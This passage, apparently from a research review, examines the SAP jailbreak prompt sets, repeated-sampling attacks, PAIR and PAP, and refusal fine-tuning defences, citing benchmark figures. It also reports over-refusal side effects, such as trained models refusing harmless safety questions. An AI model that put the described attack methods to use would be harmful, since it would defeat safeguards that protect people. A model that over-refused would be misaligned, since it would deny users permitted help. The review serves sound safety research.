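If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 by sending each of 50 undisguised harmful requests 100 times. Every request got past the model at least once according to phrase matching, and half did according to the stricter judge. That judge may also make mistakes, and picking the worst of 100 replies gives it many chances to do so.

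Even so, the result changes how we should read Llama 2's near-perfect scores on SAP. Zhang, Ding and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of replies, to zero, so their 0.56% figure reflects only the model's most likely reply to each prompt. It does not measure how often the same prompts would work for someone who tried them repeatedly.

### What a fixed public set can still measure

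Once a model refuses nearly every prompt in a set, the set can no longer distinguish it from a safer model. Llama 2 and Llama 3 differ by less than half a percentage point on SAP200, which is almost no evidence of which is harder to attack. A low score is also ambiguous because the prompts have been public since 2023. A developer may have trained the model on them or on close imitations, and the model may have learned their style without becoming more resistant in general. A high score is easier to interpret, because a model that complies with well-known prompts from 2023 has an obvious weakness.

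Some small models still show that weakness. Du, Fan and colleagues ran their SAP30 test on newer models in *MoGUv2* (September 2025), and the example in their appendix again uses a single story. Measured by phrase matching, the attacks succeeded 49% of the time on undefended Mistral-7B, 50% on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 42% on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek's R1 series. The rate was 0% on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, also undefended. These results do not extend to the leading models of 2026, which are far larger and have had much more safety training.

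A fixed set of prompts is also useful for checking whether a later change has damaged a model's safeguards. Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary instructions, none of them chosen to make it unsafe. The model's average harmfulness rating rose from 1.00 to 4.41 out of 5 on SAP30, but only from 1.04 to 2.06 on plain requests from AdvBench.

Mixing 1,000 safety examples into the training data brought the rating for plain requests back to 1.12 but left the rating for SAP30 at 4.46. Anyone who checked the model only with plain requests would have concluded that the safety examples had worked. The age of the prompts matters little here because the comparison is between two versions of one model under the same test.

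### What newer evaluations use

Newer evaluations tend to separate two things that a SAP prompt combines: the harmful request and the disguise around it. Researchers start from a shared list of requests, apply several attacks to each one and judge the replies by a common standard. Nguyen and colleagues name HarmBench and JailbreakBench as two frameworks that standardise this kind of test. They took the criteria for their stricter judgement from StrongREJECT, which supplies both requests and a scoring method. The score for a reply is

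*z* = (1 − *r*) · (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8,

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. A refusal always scores 0. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, which Nguyen and colleagues count as a success because it is above 0.5. A vague reply rated 2 on both scores 0.25 and fails, even if it contains no refusal phrase. SAP's evaluator, by contrast, receives only the output and a general instruction to rate its harm.

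Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, use this design to test a defence on four models. They applied 12 attacks to each of 808 requests from StrongREJECT and AdvBench, for 9,696 prompts in total. Because they also have each request in its plain form, they can measure the effect of the disguise. They kept seven of the attacks out of the defence's training data to see whether it works against unfamiliar ones. They also ran PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps revising its prompt in response to the target's replies, which a fixed set of prompts like SAP cannot do.

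Other recent studies also combine several kinds of attack. *SoK* (2025), an evaluation of filters that guard language models, uses 1,000 collected prompts as well as attacks that adapt to the target or take several turns. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports results on JailbreakBench and runs three attacks on seven open models, including Llama 2 and Vicuna. None of these studies lists SAP among its attacks, although Assogba and colleagues include an automated form of payload splitting, one of the techniques that SAP's first prompts took from Kang and colleagues.

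The newer tests still select attacks that are known to work. Assogba and colleagues chose their 12 attacks partly because each had succeeded at least 30% of the time on at least one of their four models. This makes the undefended models look weaker than a random choice of attacks would. It distorts their main comparison less, because every defence faces the same attacks.

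## Training models to refuse the prompts

### The defence loop

To make a model safer, Deng and colleagues combine the generation loop with refusal fine-tuning, which is further training on attack prompts paired with a refusal as the desired answer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate an original set of attack prompts. In the experiments this was SAP5, SAP10 or SAP30.
2. Test the target model on the original set and keep the prompts that still draw harmful output.
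3. Show the kept prompts to the attack model as examples, so that it writes more like them.
4. Fine-tune the target to refuse the new prompts.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the target resists the original set well enough.

Each round of training concentrates on the target model's remaining weaknesses. Suppose the target complies with 30 of the 40 prompts in SAP5. The attack model imitates those 30, and the target trains on the imitations. If only four prompts still work in the next test, the next batch of training prompts will imitate those four.

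Deng and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. This let them train each model on a single graphics card, with 24 GB of memory for Alpaca-LoRA-7B and 48 GB for Alpaca-LoRA-13B. Each fine-tuning run passed over its data 20 times. Every desired answer was a refusal, and Deng and colleagues describe no harmless requests in the training data. Aatrox103's repository includes an example script for one round of fine-tuning.

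### Results on the two Alpaca models

The table gives average harmfulness scores before and after training.

| Model | Original set | SAP20 | Dual-Use | BAD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None (before training) | 8.49 | 6.63 | 4.12 |
| 7B | SAP5 | 0.01 | 2.14 | 1.69 |
| 7B | SAP10 | 0.06 | 2.08 | 0.96 |
| 7B | SAP30 | 0.01 | 1.96 | 0.93 |
| 13B | None (before training) | 8.30 | 6.33 | 3.44 |
| 13B | SAP5 | 1.07 | 3.39 | 1.83 |
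| 13B | SAP10 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| 13B | SAP30 | 2.97 | 4.57 | 1.53 |

Training that started from only 40 prompts took the 7B model from complying with most of SAP20 to refusing almost all of it. An average score of 0.01 over 160 prompts means the outputs scored one or two points in total.

SAP20 is the easiest of the three tests because the same attack model wrote both its prompts and the training prompts, on the same eight topics and in the same style. Dual-Use is harder, but it is not fully independent because some of SAP's starting prompts came from Kang and colleagues. After training with SAP5, the 7B model's score on Dual-Use was still about a third of what it had been. An average of 2.14 over 51 prompts means that at most 18 outputs scored above 5.

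BAD+ differs most from the training data. After training, the model refused the request for help with a theft, which it had previously accepted, although no training prompt dealt specifically with theft. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the defence extends beyond its training topics. But a model that had learned to refuse almost everything would also have refused this request and scored close to 0 for harmfulness on all three tests, so the scores in the table do not show which of the two happened.

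More training data did not always help. The 13B model scored 0.25 on SAP20 after training with SAP10 but 2.97 after training with SAP30, and its Dual-Use score rose from 1.06 to 4.57. Overfitting probably contributed, but with one result per setting, chance differences between training runs could also account for part of the gap.

### Overfitting and the fixed-set comparison

A model overfits when it adapts so closely to its training data that it behaves badly on other inputs. After several rounds, overfitting made the model refuse and then keep writing. In Deng and colleagues' example, the refusal is followed by a term from iPhone programming, remarks about the model's randomness, and a new instruction in the style of an attack prompt. Even the two refusals they present as successes contain a stray word or fragment and an unnecessary closing sentence.

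The evaluator rates the whole output, and text after a refusal can raise the score, so the 13B model's average of 2.97 may overstate how often it complied. A count of refusals would show whether it does, but Deng and colleagues report only average scores.

The researchers found that stray text was especially common when they trained on the same prompts in every round. To test whether new prompts help, they trained the 13B model with SAP30 twice, once with the full loop and once on the original prompts alone. The loop gave somewhat lower harmfulness scores on all three tests and greatly reduced the overfitting on BAD+.

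This comparison changes two things at once, because the loop both selects the prompts that still work and replaces them with new ones. Later work supports combining the two. *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that repeatedly checks which attacks the current model fails to refuse, then trains on those attacks and variants of them. Fewer attacks succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat after this training than after training on a fixed collection, even one that covered all three of the paper's attack types.

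The value of selecting hard prompts is less clear. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, sampled 64 replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 attack prompts and had three classifiers vote on each reply. A prompt's difficulty was its harmful rate,

*hr* = (number of harmful replies) / 64.

The researchers kept the 2,388 prompts that worked at least once but not every time, then trained one copy of the model on the hardest half and another on a random half. In a separate test, the attack success rate fell from 11.5% to 2.1% with the hardest half and to 3.1% with the random half. When every training prompt sometimes works, choosing the hardest ones evidently adds little, at least if the training data contain only attacks.

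Their data also point to a weakness in the SAP loop's retest. Of the prompts they kept, 31% worked less than 5% of the time. A loop that judges each prompt by a single reply would usually count such a prompt as solved and drop it, even though someone who tried it repeatedly could still succeed.

### Effects on ordinary abilities

Deng and colleagues checked for side effects with five standard tests. The table gives the share of correct answers before training and the range across the three trained versions of each model.

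| Test | Task | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science questions | 0.763 | 0.766–0.769 | 0.763 | 0.763–0.769 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 0.788 | 0.787–0.788 | 0.792 | 0.788–0.794 |
| CB | Judging whether a writer is committed to a claim | 0.589 | 0.536–0.625 | 0.589 | 0.607–0.625 |
| COPA | Choosing the likelier cause or effect | 0.870 | 0.807–0.880 | 0.900 | 0.900–0.910 |
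| RACE | Reading comprehension from school exams | 0.416 | 0.412–0.415 | 0.425 | 0.417–0.425 |

"Attack Prompt Generation for Red Teaming and Defending Large Language Models" concludes that the training had little effect on performance on other language tasks and sometimes improved it. Scores on the three larger tests, ARC-Easy, BoolQ and RACE, support the claim of little effect, since none moved by more than 0.8 percentage points. The improvements are mostly noise. CB has only 56 questions, so the fall from 0.589 to 0.536 is a difference of three answers, and the rise to 0.625 is a difference of two. COPA has 100 questions, so its reported score of 0.807 is impossible and is probably a misprint for 0.870.

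The format of the tests is a bigger problem than their size. Deng and colleagues used EleutherAI's evaluation harness, which scores such questions by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed answers. The model never writes a reply, so it cannot refuse. A model that refused every science question in conversation could still score 0.763 on ARC-Easy. Deng and colleagues did not measure how often the trained models refused harmless requests.

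### Eraser's test of refusal training

*Eraser* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares its own defence, which tries to make a model forget harmful knowledge, with a baseline called RSFT, based on Deng and colleagues' work. For RSFT, Lu and colleagues ran three kinds of attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, collected the prompts that worked and trained the model to give the same refusal to all of them. They describe no step in which an attack model writes new prompts between rounds. RSFT therefore tests training on successful attacks but not the full SAP loop, and its attacks were not SAP's.

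They left a fourth attack, PAP, out of training. In PAP, a language model rewrites a harmful request as a persuasive appeal, and the most harmful of five replies is scored. RSFT reduced the attack's success rate from 67.30% to 13.65%. This is good evidence that refusal training can carry over to unfamiliar ways of disguising a request. It is weaker evidence for unfamiliar subjects, because the training attacks and this test drew on the same list of harmful requests.

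The side effects were much worse than Deng and colleagues' results suggest. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the model's accuracy fell from 47.03% to 42.38%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a drop this large is not noise, unlike the fall on CB from 53.57% to 46.42%, which is four answers. Lu and colleagues also asked 150 harmless questions about harmful topics, such as what the legal risks of an activity are or how to dissuade someone from it. The original model refused 8.00% of them and the RSFT model refused 48.99%. When asked about the hazards of firearms, the original model listed ten, whereas the RSFT model replied that it could not promote violence.

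Another of their experiments shows that damaging a model can make it seem safer. They trained Llama-2 to unlearn random strings of text, which contain no harmful knowledge. The success rate of one popular attack fell from 19.61% to 5.38%, while average accuracy on seven ability tests fell from 63.59% to 61.65%. When they added training that restored the model's abilities, the attack's success rate rose back to 19.03%. RSFT lowered average accuracy to 61.31%, so some of its protection may also have come from general damage.

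Lu and colleagues were proposing an alternative to the baseline, so they had a reason to want it to look weak. Wang and colleagues had the same incentive but found a smaller effect. They describe RSFT as iterative, which is closer to Deng and colleagues' loop. They measured refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. RSFT raised false refusals from 28.80% to 36.42% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 3.20% to 6.00% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eraser also raised them on Llama-2, to 33.33%, although Lu and colleagues had found almost no increase.

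The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. Lu and colleagues based theirs on the same topics as the harmful requests used in training, where excessive refusal is most likely. Neither set of results applies directly to Alpaca, which started with almost no safety training.

### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

A harmful request usually contains a good deal of harmless wording, and refusal training attaches the refusal to all of it. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this explanation by removing the harmful part of each training request and keeping the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. They trained models to minimise

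*L* = *α* · *L*(harmful) + (1 − *α*) · *L*(harmless),

where the first term measures how far the model is from refusing harmful requests, the second how far it is from answering harmless ones, and *α* sets the balance between them. A version of Llama-3 with its safeguards removed refused 3.63% of the cleaned-up requests before training. With *α* = 1, which means training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. With *α* = 0.2 it still refused 71.37%.

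The training that Deng and colleagues describe corresponds to *α* = 1. SAP prompts may also be especially likely to cause this effect. Much of each prompt is an innocent-looking story or role, so a model trained to refuse these prompts could learn to refuse role-play in general.

Gupta and colleagues measured something similar, using harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. They also tried alternating the attack prompts with an equal number of such harmless prompts, each paired with a helpful answer. These are their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

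| Training data | Attack success rate | Look-alikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Attacks only, hardest half | 2.1% | 80–84% | 32.0% |
| Attacks only, random half | 3.1% | 74–79% | 35.7% |
| Mixed, hardest half | 5.1% | 49–51% | 14.3% |
| Mixed, random half | 7.9% | 30–40% | 16.7% |

Training on attacks alone made the model refuse about a third of ordinary requests. The same amount of training on ordinary prompts left the refusal rate almost unchanged from before training, at 4.7%, so the attack data caused the increase. Gupta and colleagues used the model's own safe replies as the desired answers, so training answers other than stock refusals can also cause this problem.

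### Remedies and alternatives

Mixing in harmless requests recovers part of the loss, and how much depends on the requests chosen. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless requests built from the wording of their harmful training data. The model refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems when trained with the general instructions, but only 0.99% when trained with the matched requests. The matched requests gave a somewhat weaker defence, with 7.95% of harmful requests succeeding on one test instead of 1.36%. Developers of some open models already include such examples. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on a 65-billion-parameter model, describes safety data made up of direct attacks, disguised attacks and harmless prompts that look risky.

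The proportion of refusals can also be far lower than in SAP's training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the training data was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Disguised prompts like SAP's may require a higher proportion.

A comparison of finished models suggests that safety does not require frequent refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (*r* = −0.032) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata-7B refused 40.70% and complied with 11.70%. This is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' results, because a particular training step can reduce one error while increasing the other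 even if some developers, with better data or methods, keep both low.

OpenAI has moved away from training models only to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show the weakness of that approach with two requests for the same information about igniting fireworks material. The company's o3 model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. For GPT-5, they instead rewarded each reply according to

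*r* = *h* · *s*,

where *h* rates its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both from 0 to 1. A dangerous reply earns nothing however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives earns more. SAP's training, by contrast, teaches the same kind of stock refusal for every prompt. In a controlled comparison using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the new method was safer than refusal training on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones.

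Leading models still over-refuse, but how often they do so now varies by subject. In 2026 Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. On cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.
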